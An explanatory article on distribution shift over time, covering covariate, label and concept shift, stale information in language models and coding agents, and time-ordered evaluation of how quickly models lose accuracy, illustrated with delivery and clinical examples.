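# Distribution shift over time: when a model's picture of the world is out of date

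## What it means for a model to be out of date

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a predictive model learned from and the cases it is used on. Time is one of its most common causes. A model learns from past records and then stays the same while roads, prices, habits and software keep changing. Its predictions can become badly wrong even though the program around it keeps running and reports no errors. This problem has long affected models that forecast loan defaults or travel times, and it also affects language models and the programming tools built on them.

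On 26 July 2026, Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority opened a three-lane bridge between Al Khail Road and Al Asayel Street, which it expects to cut travel time on that route from about 20 minutes to five, according to Khaleej Times' *Rush-hour drive on Dubai's newest bridge to Business Bay* (2026). Suppose a grocery company in the city has an app that estimates delivery times, using a model built at the end of June from the previous six months of trips. On 27 July, a customer at the far end of the route places an order. The app estimates a 20-minute drive, as it would have in June, but the courier arrives in five.

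### The same-distribution assumption

The company's records of past trips are its training data. Each record pairs an input, x (the address, the hour, the number of free couriers), with the right answer, y (the number of minutes the trip took). Real systems use far more inputs. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) includes a grocery-delivery dataset from a large technology company with 225 inputs per order, including courier availability, navigation data and averages over earlier periods.

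Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that turn an input into a prediction, until the predictions fit the past trips well. The model is then fixed, so the same input will produce the same output whatever has happened in the city since. Deployment means using this fixed model on live orders, possibly for a long time. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, part of an online textbook on deep learning, uses a cat door with a built-in cat detector as its standard case, because nobody updates the detector after the door leaves the shop.

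The usual reason for expecting a rule that fits old trips to fit new ones is an assumption about distributions. A distribution, P(x, y), describes how often every combination of input and answer occurs, which here means how many orders come from each district at each hour and how long those trips take. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the standard form of the assumption, in which the training pairs are independent draws from an "unknown, but fixed distribution" and every later case comes from the same distribution. The bridge changes the distribution, so it is no longer fixed. *Generalization*, another part of the deep-learning textbook, states that once the distribution can shift between training and use, nothing follows about accuracy on new cases without a further assumption about how the old and new distributions are related.

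More historical data would not have helped. According to Truck News' *Gordie Howe bridge opens with promise of faster, more efficient trucking*, Canada's government expects the Gordie Howe International Bridge between Detroit and Windsor to save commercial carriers about 850,000 hours a year. The bridge is the first new crossing between Ontario and Michigan in more than 60 years, so even a haulier with fifty years of perfect records would have had no record of a trip over a new crossing there.

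Sometimes a model causes the change that makes it out of date. Seldin gives the example of a model that predicts congestion on a network link. If the operator reroutes traffic because of the prediction, the prediction stops being true.

### One model, several error rates

To put a number on how wrong a model is, one needs a measure of a single mistake, the loss. For delivery times the gap in minutes will do: a prediction of 20 for a trip that takes five has a loss of 15. The expected error is the average loss over a distribution. For a model f and a distribution P,

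R_P(f) = E[ |f(x) − y| ], where the pair (x, y) comes from P.

This formula depends on both the model and the distribution P. Textbooks often leave P out of the symbol because it never changes in their setting. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) keeps it as a subscript, and defines one risk for the domain that supplied the training data and another for the domain where the model is deployed. The subscript matters a great deal for an out-of-date model, because the distribution has changed since the training data was collected.

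For example, suppose that 30% of the company's trips use the Al Asayel route and 70% go elsewhere, and that the model predicts 20 minutes for every trip on the route. In June, its predictions are off by an average of four minutes on the route and two minutes elsewhere. After the opening, trips on the route average five minutes and all take less than 20, so the model's predictions for the route are now off by an average of 15 minutes.

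| Situation | Calculation | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| June model, June trips | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 | 2.6 minutes |
| June model, bridge open | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 15 | 5.9 minutes |
| June model, bridge open, half of all orders on the route | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 15 | 8.5 minutes |
| New model, bridge open | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 | 1.7 minutes |

The error more than doubles between the top two rows, although the model's weights are identical. It rises again when faster deliveries attract customers at the far end of the route, with no further change to the roads. The bridge changed the right answer for a given order (concept shift), and the new customers changed the mix of orders (covariate shift). Label shift is a change in how common each answer is.

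The last row supposes that engineers train a new model on trips over the bridge and that it misses by only one minute on the route, because traffic there has become more regular. The fair way to measure the effect of being out of date is to compare the old model with this new one. The old model's error is 4.2 minutes per trip higher (5.9 versus 1.7), a bigger gap than the rise in its error since June. A falling error doesn't prove that a model is current, because error can fall even as a model ages. Rubachev and colleagues saw this in data on loan defaults, and they point out that a model trained on the later period would have done better still.

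The new distribution also doesn't settle on the day the bridge opens. One resident told Khaleej Times that the bridge's real effect would show only after the summer holidays. Two tunnels and another bridge were also due to open by the end of August.

### Why the usual test does not show it

Engineers test models before deployment on data the models were not trained on. They commonly hold out about a fifth of the records at random, train on the rest, and use the average loss on the held-out records to estimate the expected error. This works well and exposes a model that has merely memorised its training trips. *Generalization* explains that because the model is fixed before testing, estimating its expected error only requires estimating a mean.

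Every trip in the company's records, held out or not, dates from January to June, and none of them crossed the bridge. The test therefore estimates the mean error in June, which is 2.6 minutes. A larger test set, even one with ten million trips, would only make that estimate more precise. It couldn't be used to estimate the later mean error of 5.9 minutes, because at the end of June there were no trips from the later distribution to sample.

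Suppose the company waits, and shuffles together all its trips from January to September. Bridge trips now fall into both the training and test parts. The model learns the five-minute drive in training and does well on the test, so the score describes a model that has already seen the change. *Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark of datasets collected over time, scored models on the same later examples after training either on earlier periods only or on all periods mixed. Models trained only on earlier periods did much worse on every task. Harder examples can't explain this gap, because both scores came from the same ones.

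Random splits remain common partly because many datasets lack timestamps. Rubachev and colleagues examined 100 datasets that researchers use to compare models on tabular data. Time could matter in 53 of them, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to test for it. It is better to train on earlier records and test on later ones, as *Drift Happens* (2026) does period by period, though this too can reveal only changes that have already happened.

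After deployment, the correct answers become known, but the delay varies. A grocer learns within the hour how long a trip took. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists slower cases: a bank may confirm a fraud only when a chargeback comes in, and learns of a loan default months after it lent the money. Checking the incoming cases is not always a substitute. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes the extreme version, in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same, so no one could detect the change from the pictures alone. The bridge is a milder case, since the orders come from the same addresses at the same hours as before.

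### Stale information and missing information

Suppose a customer orders from a street that the city finished last week. The street is missing from the company's map, so the software returns an error and somebody looks into it. For the Al Asayel route, the system does have a figure, 20 minutes, but it is stale, meaning that it was right when someone recorded it in June and has since become wrong. Stale information still produces an answer of the right form and a believable size. If the model also outputs a confidence score, the score will be as high as it was in June, because the same weights compute it from the same inputs.

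Software is a good place to study the difference, because programmers record exactly when each thing changed. A repository contains a software project's files and their history. A commit is one recorded change to a repository, and also identifies the state of the code after that change. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which enables it to answer questions and write code. That text usually doesn't include a company's private code, so developers add retrieval, in which software fetches relevant documents or code and places them in the model's input before it answers.

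*When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares stale information with missing information. The researchers collected 17 cases from five Python projects where a commit changed the arguments a function takes. Two language models then wrote code that called the function. The researchers varied only the retrieved snippet, which showed the current version of the function, the version from one commit earlier, both, or neither. The prompt did not indicate which version was current.

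Given only the old version, one model (Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct) wrote an obsolete call in 15 of 17 cases and the other (gpt-4.1-mini) in 13. Obsolete calls dropped sharply when the models were given the current version as well. Given neither version, the models wrote no obsolete calls, but only 1 completion in 17 passed, and most of the rest matched neither the old form nor the new one. Stale information therefore led to code that would have been correct one commit earlier, while missing information mostly led to code that would not have been correct at any date. This contrast is more useful than the figures themselves. The sample is small, both models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and the prompt told them to use the snippet, so Weng and colleagues treat the figures as an upper bound on the effect, not an estimate of how often it occurs in practice.

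A stale report can contain valid facts and still be wrong about which version of the code they describe. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a small program that should shift each letter four places along the alphabet. An earlier draft shifted letters by 12, and a bug report on that draft listed valid inputs and expected outputs. These were still valid after the repair, but the report no longer described the current code. When the researchers attached the old report to the repaired program, a language model with 7 billion weights changed the 4 back to 12 in all five repetitions. A model twice the size left this program alone, but old reports led it to break correct code in 12 of 27 tasks, compared with 4 of 27 for the smaller model.

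The line between stale and missing is not always clear, because stale information may point to something that no longer exists. Whether anyone notices depends on what happens when the information is used. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested this with Claude Code, a coding agent (a language model that uses tools to read, edit and run code in a repository). In one case the project's written instructions gave an outdated test command. In 64 of 80 runs the agent made at least one call that ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of these calls as an error because the agent had passed the output through a second command that finished normally. In another case the instructions named a folder that no longer existed. Claude Code flagged this more often, in 20 of 24 runs with one model and 13 of 31 with another. The agents still fixed the assigned bug in nearly every run, but they did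 extra work.

### Where an old picture is stored

The grocery company may have its outdated 20-minute estimate stored in several places. The estimate is in the model's weights. It may also be in the road map that the software consults for each order, if the map was last downloaded in June. And a dispatcher may have left a note for the next shift: "Al Asayel, allow 20 minutes". Language models have a counterpart to each of these places.

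A model's weights hold its parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can produce without reading anything. This knowledge ends at the training cutoff, the latest date represented in the training data. For example, the Gordie Howe bridge opened to cars and trucks on 27 July 2026, as The Vindicator's *New bridge links Canada, US* (2026) reported. A model with a cutoff that spring has learned only from articles written before the bridge opened, so it will probably describe the crossing as unfinished unless it has something newer to read. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) measured the loss more broadly and found that a model trained on past news had 30% higher perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on text from later months than a model adapted to more recent data.

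A model also gets information from the documents or code it reads, and retrieval is useful because these can be much newer than the weights. A delivery model gets the same benefit if one of its inputs is last week's average travel time, which lets it begin to correct itself in August without retraining. But retrieval usually searches an index, which is a copy made at some moment and goes out of date. Weng and colleagues note that an index, a cache or an outside search service may return code from an older state of a repository. This code does not look out of place because it comes from the right project and often has the right function name.

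A coding agent remembers nothing from earlier sessions except what it or its users wrote down, and these notes can go out of date. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) prepared such guidance from a repository as it stood before a release, then checked it against the release. A single change could make guidance obsolete in several files, including lines that never mention the part that changed. Agents can also follow such notes over the code itself. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), 90.1% of their choices followed an outdated instruction file.

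Updating one store doesn't update the others. The company could retrain its model on August trips and still promise 20 minutes, because the map still routes every order along the old road. A newly released language model will write obsolete calls if the index it uses dates from last year, and updating the index doesn't correct an outdated note that nobody has deleted.

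## Working out which kind of change has occurred

When a model's error rises, the right repair depends on what has changed. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, imagine a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that works well in the hospital where researchers developed it but badly in another. The measurements at the second hospital follow a different distribution, so investigators apply a standard correction, which gives more weight to the training records that resemble the new ones. Accuracy hardly improves, because the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. Reweighting patients can't correct that difference, so the investigators need to recalibrate the readings.

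### Two ways to split one distribution

Probability theory gives two ways to write the joint distribution of inputs and answers as a product:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

The bar in P(y|x) means "given". Suppose a model uses patients' ages and symptoms to predict whether they have a disease. P(x) is then the mix of ages and symptoms among everyone who comes to the clinic, and P(y|x) is the chance that a patient with a particular age and symptoms has the disease. P(y) is the share of patients who have the disease, and P(x|y) is the mix of ages and symptoms among patients who have it, or among those who don't.

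Each of the three standard types of shift changes one of these factors. The clinical examples in the table come from Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), whose software library *dashi* measures such changes in health data.

| Type | What changes | What the definition holds fixed | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of inputs | The right answer for a given input | The demographics of the patients change |
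| Label shift | P(y), the frequency of each class | The inputs typical of each class | A disease becomes more common in one season |
| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input | P(x), but only in the strictest definitions | A new treatment alters the course of the disease |

Butler and colleagues add the remaining combination, in which P(y) stays the same and P(x|y) changes, as when a new scanner produces different images of the same disease. An image that used to indicate the disease may no longer do so. Because P(y|x) normally changes too, this case belongs with concept shift.

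The types of shift overlap because of Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x). If a disease becomes rarer and its symptoms stay the same, a patient with those symptoms is less likely to have it than before. Label shift therefore changes P(y|x) too, and would always count as concept shift if that term covered every change in P(y|x). The term is more useful if it covers only the changes in P(y|x) that a change in class frequencies can't explain.

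In most two-class problems, covariate shift, which leaves P(y|x) fixed, and label shift, which leaves P(x|y) fixed, rule each other out. If both stayed fixed, P′(x)/P(x) would have to equal P′(y)/P(y) for every input and class that occur together, where P′ is the distribution after the change. In diagnosis, for example, some symptoms occur both in people with the disease and in people without it, so the frequencies of the two classes would have to change by the same factor. Because these frequencies add up to one, the factor must be one, which means that nothing has changed.

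### Covariate shift: more old patients

Suppose a diagnostic model is wrong about 5% of young patients and 20% of old ones. The clinic's patients are 80% young and 20% old, so the total error is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%.

A large retirement home then opens nearby, and the mix becomes 30% young and 70% old:

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%.

The error almost doubles, although the model does exactly as well on each age group as before. The calculation relies on the newly arrived old patients resembling the earlier ones. If the residents of the home are frailer than the earlier old patients, two age groups describe the input too coarsely, and the 20% may no longer hold.

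Whether this model needs replacing depends on why it does worse on old patients. Their symptoms may be ambiguous, so that even someone who knew P(y|x) exactly would misdiagnose 20% of them. In that case no model could do better with these inputs, and the clinic now has patients who are harder to diagnose. Amos Storkey makes a similar point about smoking in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009). A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke. Leaving passive smoking aside, it doesn't change the risk of lung cancer for a person with given habits, so a predictor that estimated this risk correctly before the ban still does so afterwards.

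Real models only approximate P(y|x), and training makes the approximation best where the training inputs were common. This is clearest when a model has limited capacity. Suppose the right answer is always x², the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model can only fit a straight line. The best line by squared error is x − 1/6, which is never off by more than 0.17 in that range. If the inputs shift to between 2 and 3, the same line predicts 2.83 at x = 3, where the right answer is 9. A line fitted to the new range would again be off by at most 0.17, so the best line has changed even though the relationship between x and y has not.

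A flexible model can have the same trouble if it has little data. Only 200 of the clinic's 1,000 training records were for old patients. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, warn that the prediction rule may need to change even when P(y|x) has not, because learning from finite data may favour simple functions that fit well only where the training inputs were frequent. Storkey accepts that adapting to the new inputs can help but regards the gain as computational. Adapting lets engineers use a simple model in the region that matters now, whereas a rich enough model, with enough data, would fit everywhere and need no adapting.

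### Label shift: a rarer disease

A medical test has 90% sensitivity (it raises an alarm for 90% of people with the disease) and 90% specificity (it raises no alarm for 90% of people without it). The disease's prevalence, the share of people who have it, falls from 10% to 2%. The results per 1,000 people tested are as follows.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 20 |
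| True alarms | 90 | 18 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 50% | about 15.5% |
| Missed cases plus false alarms | 100 | 100 |

(The match with the earlier 15.5% is a coincidence.) An alarm used to be right half the time and is now right less than one time in six. But the total error is 10% in both columns, so a team that tracked only this number would see no change. The test is also poorly suited to the new situation. At 2% prevalence, it makes 100 mistakes per 1,000 people, while a rule that never raised an alarm would make 20, though that rule would miss all 20 people who are ill.

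Label shift leaves the inputs typical of each class unchanged, so it must change the odds of disease by the same factor for every input. Among people with an alarm, the odds fall from 90:90 to 18:98, a factor of 9/49. Among people without an alarm, they fall by the same factor, from 10:810 to 2:882, as do the overall odds, from 1:9 to 1:49. A change that makes the disease less likely for some symptoms and more likely for others is therefore not label shift.

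### Concept shift: a new definition

Butler and colleagues describe how the definition of sepsis changed from the Sepsis-2 criteria, which emphasized signs of inflammation, to the Sepsis-3 criteria, which emphasize signs of organ dysfunction. Suppose a model flags 100 patients a month, of whom 90 have sepsis under the old criteria but only 60 under the new ones. False alarms rise from 10 to 40, even though the patients, their measurements and the flags are the same.

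Reweighting the patients would not help here, because the mix of patients hasn't changed. Label shift doesn't fit either. When the disease became rarer in the previous example, alarms fell from 180 to 116 per 1,000 people, but this model still flags 100 patients a month. The new definition may well have made sepsis rarer in the hospital's records, so a fall in P(y) is not enough to establish label shift. An engineer would find nothing wrong in the inputs and would have to check some diagnoses under the new criteria to discover the problem.

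### Competing names

These types have many names because several groups of researchers worked on them separately. Researchers who study data streams have written about "concept drift" since the 1980s. Hidetoshi Shimodaira defined "covariate shift" in 2000. The term "dataset shift" comes from a 2009 book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues.

In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize the terminology. They found that researchers had used many names for the general problem, including "changing environments" and "fracture points", and that published definitions of covariate shift contradicted each other. Most held P(y|x) fixed, but in one, which a co-author of the 2012 paper had helped write, P(y|x) changed. They proposed the definitions in the table above, using "prior probability shift" for label shift and holding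 P(x) fixed under concept shift when the inputs cause the answer.

The confusion persists. In their closing summary, they mistakenly hold P(y|x) fixed under prior probability shift, although their formal definition correctly fixes P(x|y). *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) makes the same mistake in its definition of label shift. If P(y) changes while P(y|x) stays fixed, P(x) must have changed, so the mistaken definition describes a covariate shift.

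*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) uses the vocabulary of data streams, in which "real" drift is a change in P(y|x), whether or not P(x) also changes, and "virtual" drift is a change in P(x). The survey lists several older meanings of "virtual drift", some of which conflict. In the original meaning, from 1993, the model had been trained on an incomplete sample of a world that had not changed. The use of "drift" and "shift" also varies between papers. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* uses "data shift" for any mismatch between training and use, and "data drift" for a gradual one. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) uses "distributional shift" for a change in P(y|x) alone.

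| Name in the literature | What it usually corresponds to |
|---|---|
| Dataset shift | Distribution shift of any type |
| Virtual drift, population drift, feature change | Covariate shift, though definitions vary |
| Prior probability shift, prior shift, target shift | Label shift |
| Real concept drift, conditional change | Concept shift |
| Data drift, distributional shift | No settled meaning |

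For any of these names, the safe course is to find out which factor the writer holds fixed.

### What causes what

It is often impossible to tell from the data alone which type of change has occurred, but knowing how the data arise can make one assumption much more plausible than another. Schölkopf and colleagues start from the idea that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect does not depend on how often the cause occurs, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other.

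When x causes y, the mechanism is P(y|x). Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of using a genetic sequence to predict how a cell will splice it. The sequences differ between species while the splicing machinery stays much the same, so covariate shift is a reasonable assumption. Predicting lung cancer from smoking is another example.

When y causes x, the mechanism is P(x|y). In handwriting recognition, for example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. If 7s become more common, people still write them in the same way, so label shift is the reasonable assumption. A scrawl that might be a 1 or a 7 is now more likely to be a 7, so P(y|x) has changed. The same applies when a disease causes symptoms. In such problems P(y|x) usually changes when P(x) does, so covariate shift is a poor assumption.

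The direction of causation is sometimes debatable. Moreno-Torres and colleagues class card fraud as a problem where x causes y, reasoning that the cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. One could just as well argue that y causes x, because the theft of the card leads to the odd purchases. Storkey treats spam this way, with the type of message determining its words.

Many models also have both causes and effects of y among their inputs. Butler and colleagues discuss a model that predicts a lung cancer diagnosis from inputs that include smoking (a cause) and weight loss (an effect). If a health service widens its screening programme, doctors find some cancers earlier, when patients have lost less weight. This changes the link between weight loss and the diagnosis, but not necessarily the link between smoking and cancer. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015)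 therefore assumes covariate shift only for the subset of inputs whose relation to y is the same in every dataset.

An unrecorded cause can also make a covariate shift look like a concept shift. Barboza and colleagues consider a treatment that doctors give more often to severely ill patients, with severity missing from the data. Suppose that treated patients recover in 90% of mild cases and 50% of severe ones. If half the treated patients are severely ill, 70% of them recover. If the share of severe cases rises to 80%, only 58% do. For a model with only the treatment as its input, this is a concept shift, although the treatment works as well as ever. For a model that also had severity as an input, it would be a covariate shift, because the recovery rates for mild and severe cases haven't changed.

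The type of change therefore depends partly on the choice of inputs, but adding an input doesn't always solve the problem. If the delivery company added an input for whether the Al Asayel bridge is open, the concept shift of 27 July would technically become a covariate shift. The model would still have learned nothing about the effect of an open bridge, because the bridge is closed in every training record from before the opening.

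### Pace and origin

Any of the three types can happen at different speeds. Gama and colleagues distinguish a sudden change, such as a replacement sensor with a different calibration, from an incremental one, such as a sensor that slowly wears out. They use "gradual" only for a period when the old and new situations alternate, as with a reader of property news whose interest shifts from houses to holiday homes but who keeps returning to houses for a while. Changes can also recur. Storkey mentions a university's network traffic, which varies over the year as different groups of students come and go. A single odd reading is an outlier, and the model does not need to adapt to it. One event can produce several patterns. The bridge, for example, changed travel times overnight and attracted new customers over a longer period.

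The origin of a change is a separate matter from its type, and the same origin can produce different types.

Outside events are the most obvious cause of change. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds* reports that users of a widely adopted sepsis-alert system had to deactivate it during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to the changed patient demographics. The pandemic also affected medical records. Butler and colleagues note that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code in the standard international list until April 2020, and that earlier cases were recorded as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A model trained on those records learned labels that later became wrong for the same kind of patient.

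Measurement can change while the world stays the same. Storkey describes an unchanging quantity x₀ that nobody sees directly and a recorded value x = f(x₀), where f differs between training and use. Inflation affects prices this way, and lighting affects photographs. This also happened with the two hospitals' monitors. According to Butler and colleagues, a software update to a scanner can have the same effect.

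Adversaries change their behaviour in response to the model. A spammer, for example, rewrites messages until they pass the current filter. Moreno-Torres and colleagues point out that such changes can introduce any type of shift.

The kind of change can also depend on how records enter the training data. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it approved the loan, so its training data leave out everyone it rejected. If it relaxes its approval rule, it will start lending to kinds of people who are missing from those data. Moreno-Torres and colleagues show that purely random selection produces no shift, selection that depends only on x can produce covariate shift, selection that depends only on y can produce label shift, and selection that depends on both can produce any type of shift.

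Finally, the model can cause the change itself. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* warns that introducing a predictive algorithm may change medical practice and with it the distribution of the data. Suppose doctors treat every flagged patient early and prevent some cases of sepsis. The share of flagged patients who go on to develop it could fall from 90% to 60%, as it did with the new definition, but this time because the early treatment worked. Engineers need to take special care when retraining a model whose predictions affect the outcomes it predicts.

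### Several types at once

Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both factors change together, because they thought these cases were rarer than the others and impossible to solve at the time. Butler and colleagues now hold that these joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare, and *Drift Happens* also describes the pure types as rare in practice. None of the three sources gives a count, but the more recent view is easier to believe. An event as large as a pandemic changes who comes to hospital, how common a disease is and how doctors record it, and there is no reason to expect only one of these to change. Theorists have started to allow for joint shifts. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) deals with the combination that arises when a label shift follows a covariate shift, or the reverse.

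Mixed changes also make it hard to say how much of the added error each change caused. Return to the clinic whose patients went from 80% young to 70% old, and suppose that a new treatment has also raised the model's error on old patients from 20% to 25%. The total error is now 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 25% = 19%, which is 11 percentage points more than the original 8%. If the change in mix is counted first, the mix accounts for 7.5 points and the treatment for 3.5. If the treatment is counted first, the mix accounts for 10 points and the treatment for 1. Both calculations are correct. On its own, the new mix would have added 7.5 points and the new treatment 1. The other 2.5 points come from the combination, since the model got worse on the group that was growing.

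### Questions for diagnosing a case

When a model's error rises, or people complain about a model whose error looks normal, an engineer can work through the following questions. The early ones take little effort to answer and can prevent a lot of statistical analysis of the wrong problem.

1. Do the inputs and answers still mean what they meant in training? Look for new equipment, units, software versions, codes and official definitions. If the readings have changed, the repair is probably to recalibrate them.

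2. When did the change begin, and has it happened before? A sudden change often has a dated event behind it. A seasonal one should also appear in last year's records, and a single bad day may need no response at all.

3. Has anyone acted on the predictions, or changed which cases receive an answer? If doctors treat flagged patients early, or a lender approves different applicants, the recorded answers are no longer comparable with the old ones.

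4. Do the inputs cause the answer, or does the answer cause the inputs? The first makes covariate shift the better starting assumption and the second makes it label shift. If the model has inputs of both kinds, examine them separately, and ask what unrecorded cause might affect both x and y.

5. Has the mix of inputs changed? If it hasn't, covariate shift is impossible. Label shift is too, unless the classes look alike to the model. That leaves concept shift, or no shift.

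6. Do similar inputs still have the same answers? This takes some recent cases with known answers, but a small number can be enough, and Storkey stresses how much even a few of them reveal. If 90% of flags were still right, a sample of 50 flagged patients would contain about 45 true cases, and chance would almost never reduce that to 30. Unchanged answers point to covariate shift. If the odds have changed by the same factor for all kinds of input, label shift is the likely explanation, and if they have changed unevenly, concept shift is.

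7. Does this type account for the whole loss? Put the new mix into the old error rates, as in the step from 8% to 15.5%, and compare the result with the error the model actually makes. A remaining gap means that something else has changed as well. If there is no gap, train a second model on recent records before replacing the first. Should it also misdiagnose 20% of the old patients, the clinic probably needs better inputs, such as an additional test, more than it needs newer data.

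## Measuring how fast a model loses accuracy

A team can estimate how accurate a new model will be in a year or two by training a model on older records and testing it on later ones. If the team's records run from 2020 to 2025, it can train a model on everything up to the end of 2022 and test that model separately on 2023, 2024 and 2025. The three scores show how accurate the model would have been in its first, second and third years of use. Any one of those years may have been unusual, so the team repeats the test with other cutoff dates.

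The way records are split into training and test sets can change which model looks best. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compared six models, from two families, that estimate the fuel use of a Canadian coast guard ship from data recorded once a second. With a random split, every model scored about as well on the test records as on its training records. At one record per second, such a split gives almost every test record close neighbours in the training data. When the researchers trained the models on the earliest 80% of the records and tested them on the rest, the tree-based models' test scores fell far below their training scores, and the ranking of the two families reversed.

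Computer security researchers have also used time-ordered testing, since malware changes constantly. *TESSERACT* (2024), a framework for evaluating malware detectors, tests a detector on successive later periods and summarizes its performance across them in one number, the area under time (AUT).

### The temporal drift matrix

In *Drift Happens*, Robin Holzinger and Riccardo Colletti arrange the scores in a table they call a temporal drift matrix. The entry M_ij is the score on period j of a model trained on all data up to and including period i. Here is an invented example with three periods and accuracy in percent.

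| | Tested on period 1 | Tested on period 2 | Tested on period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained through period 1 | 90 | 84 | 78 |
| Trained through period 2 | 89 | 91 | 85 |
| Trained through period 3 | 88 | 90 | 92 |

For periods that a model has trained on, Holzinger and Colletti test it only on the 30% of records they held back. For later periods they use every record, since the model has seen none of them. Three numbers summarise the matrix:

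- The in-distribution score is the average of the diagonal: (90 + 91 + 92) / 3 = 91.
- The future score is the average of the cells to the right of the diagonal: (84 + 78 + 85) / 3 ≈ 82.3.
- Decay is the first minus the second, about 8.7 points.

If the score is an error, where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed so that a positive decay always means worse performance. The cells to the left of the diagonal show how well newer models handle older cases, and they aren't used to calculate any of the three numbers.

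Decay averages over short and long gaps, so it doesn't measure how fast a model loses accuracy. That speed can be found by averaging the cells at each gap between training and testing, which gives what Holzinger and Colletti call a forgetting curve. In the example, accuracy averages 91 at a gap of zero, 84.5 at one period and 78 at two, so the models lose 6.5 points per period. A fourth period on the same trend would raise the decay to about 10.8 without changing the speed, so decay scores from matrices of different lengths are hard to compare.

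The oldest models also count most, because they have the most future periods to be tested on. Of the three future cells, two come from the model trained through period 1, one from the model trained through period 2, and none from the model trained through period 3.

### Accurate models that lose the most

*Drift Happens* applies this method to three datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Years | Length of a period | Score |
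|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | Classify portraits of American high-school seniors as male or female | 1905–2013 | One year | Accuracy |
| Amazon Reviews | Predict a review's star rating from its text | 2014–2023 | Half a year | Squared error, with each rating counting equally |
| arXiv | Assign research papers to seven subject categories | 2000–2025 | One year | AUC |

AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen paper that belongs to a subject higher than a randomly chosen paper that doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

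For each dataset, Holzinger and Colletti trained 19 to 21 kinds of model. On the portraits, the simplest was a multilayer perceptron, which treats an image as a list of pixel values. The others included convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image and so recognise a pattern wherever it appears. There were also residual networks (deeper convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers), vision transformers, and nine encoders that other groups had already trained on large image collections. Holzinger and Colletti froze these encoders and trained only a final layer.

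The most accurate networks lost the most accuracy on later portraits. The two strongest convolutional networks scored about 93% in their own period and lost 13.7 and 13.9 points, while the smallest perceptron started at 69% and lost 7.1. The frozen encoders lost 7.9 to 10.4 points. On the Amazon reviews, recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, were among the best at fitting the training years, and their error grew by up to 0.128, compared with 0.075 to 0.089 for a simple network that ignores word order. On arXiv, the model families trained on the data all lost about three points, but two of the frozen encoders lost 6.5 and 7.3.

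Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to inductive bias, the assumptions built into a type of network. A strong bias helps a network find the details that best separate the classes in the training years, but those details change along with hairstyles, clothing and image quality. As evidence, they map the pixels that most affect a prediction. When they extended the training data from 1950 to 1970, the convolutional network's map narrowed from spots scattered over the cheeks and mouth to two bright spots at the eyes. The perceptron's map covered the whole frame in both cases. On arXiv, all the trained families worked from the output of the same language encoder, which had already captured a paper's topic, so no family had a special advantage to lose.

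The paper cautions that model type and capacity (roughly, the number of weights) are partly confounded, and its portrait results show how much this matters.

| Network | Weights | In-distribution score | Future score | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small perceptron | 98,000 | 69% | 62.3% | 7.1 |
| Small convolutional network | 94,000 | 87% | 74.7% | 12.3 |
| Large perceptron | 2.1 million | 85% | 72.7% | 12.2 |
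| Large convolutional network | 2.1 million | 93% | 79.0% | 13.7 |

The small networks differ in decay by about five points, but the large ones differ by only 1.5. Making the perceptron bigger removed most of its apparent advantage in holding accuracy over time.

The small perceptron also had less accuracy to lose. Guessing gets about half of the portraits right. The perceptron started only 19 points above that level and lost 37% of this margin, while the large convolutional network started 43 points above it and lost 32%. Although the convolutional network lost more points, it was still the most accurate of all 21 models on future portraits. Someone choosing a model for long use should therefore compare accuracy on future data first, and the drop in accuracy second.

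The loss also varies by cutoff, which the averages don't show. With 104 yearly periods, about half of the future cells belong to the first 30 cutoffs, the last of which falls in the 1930s. Models trained up to these early cutoffs had few portraits to learn from. Among models trained through 1944, the frozen encoders lost 21.4 points and the convolutional networks lost 16.7, although the convolutional networks lost more overall.

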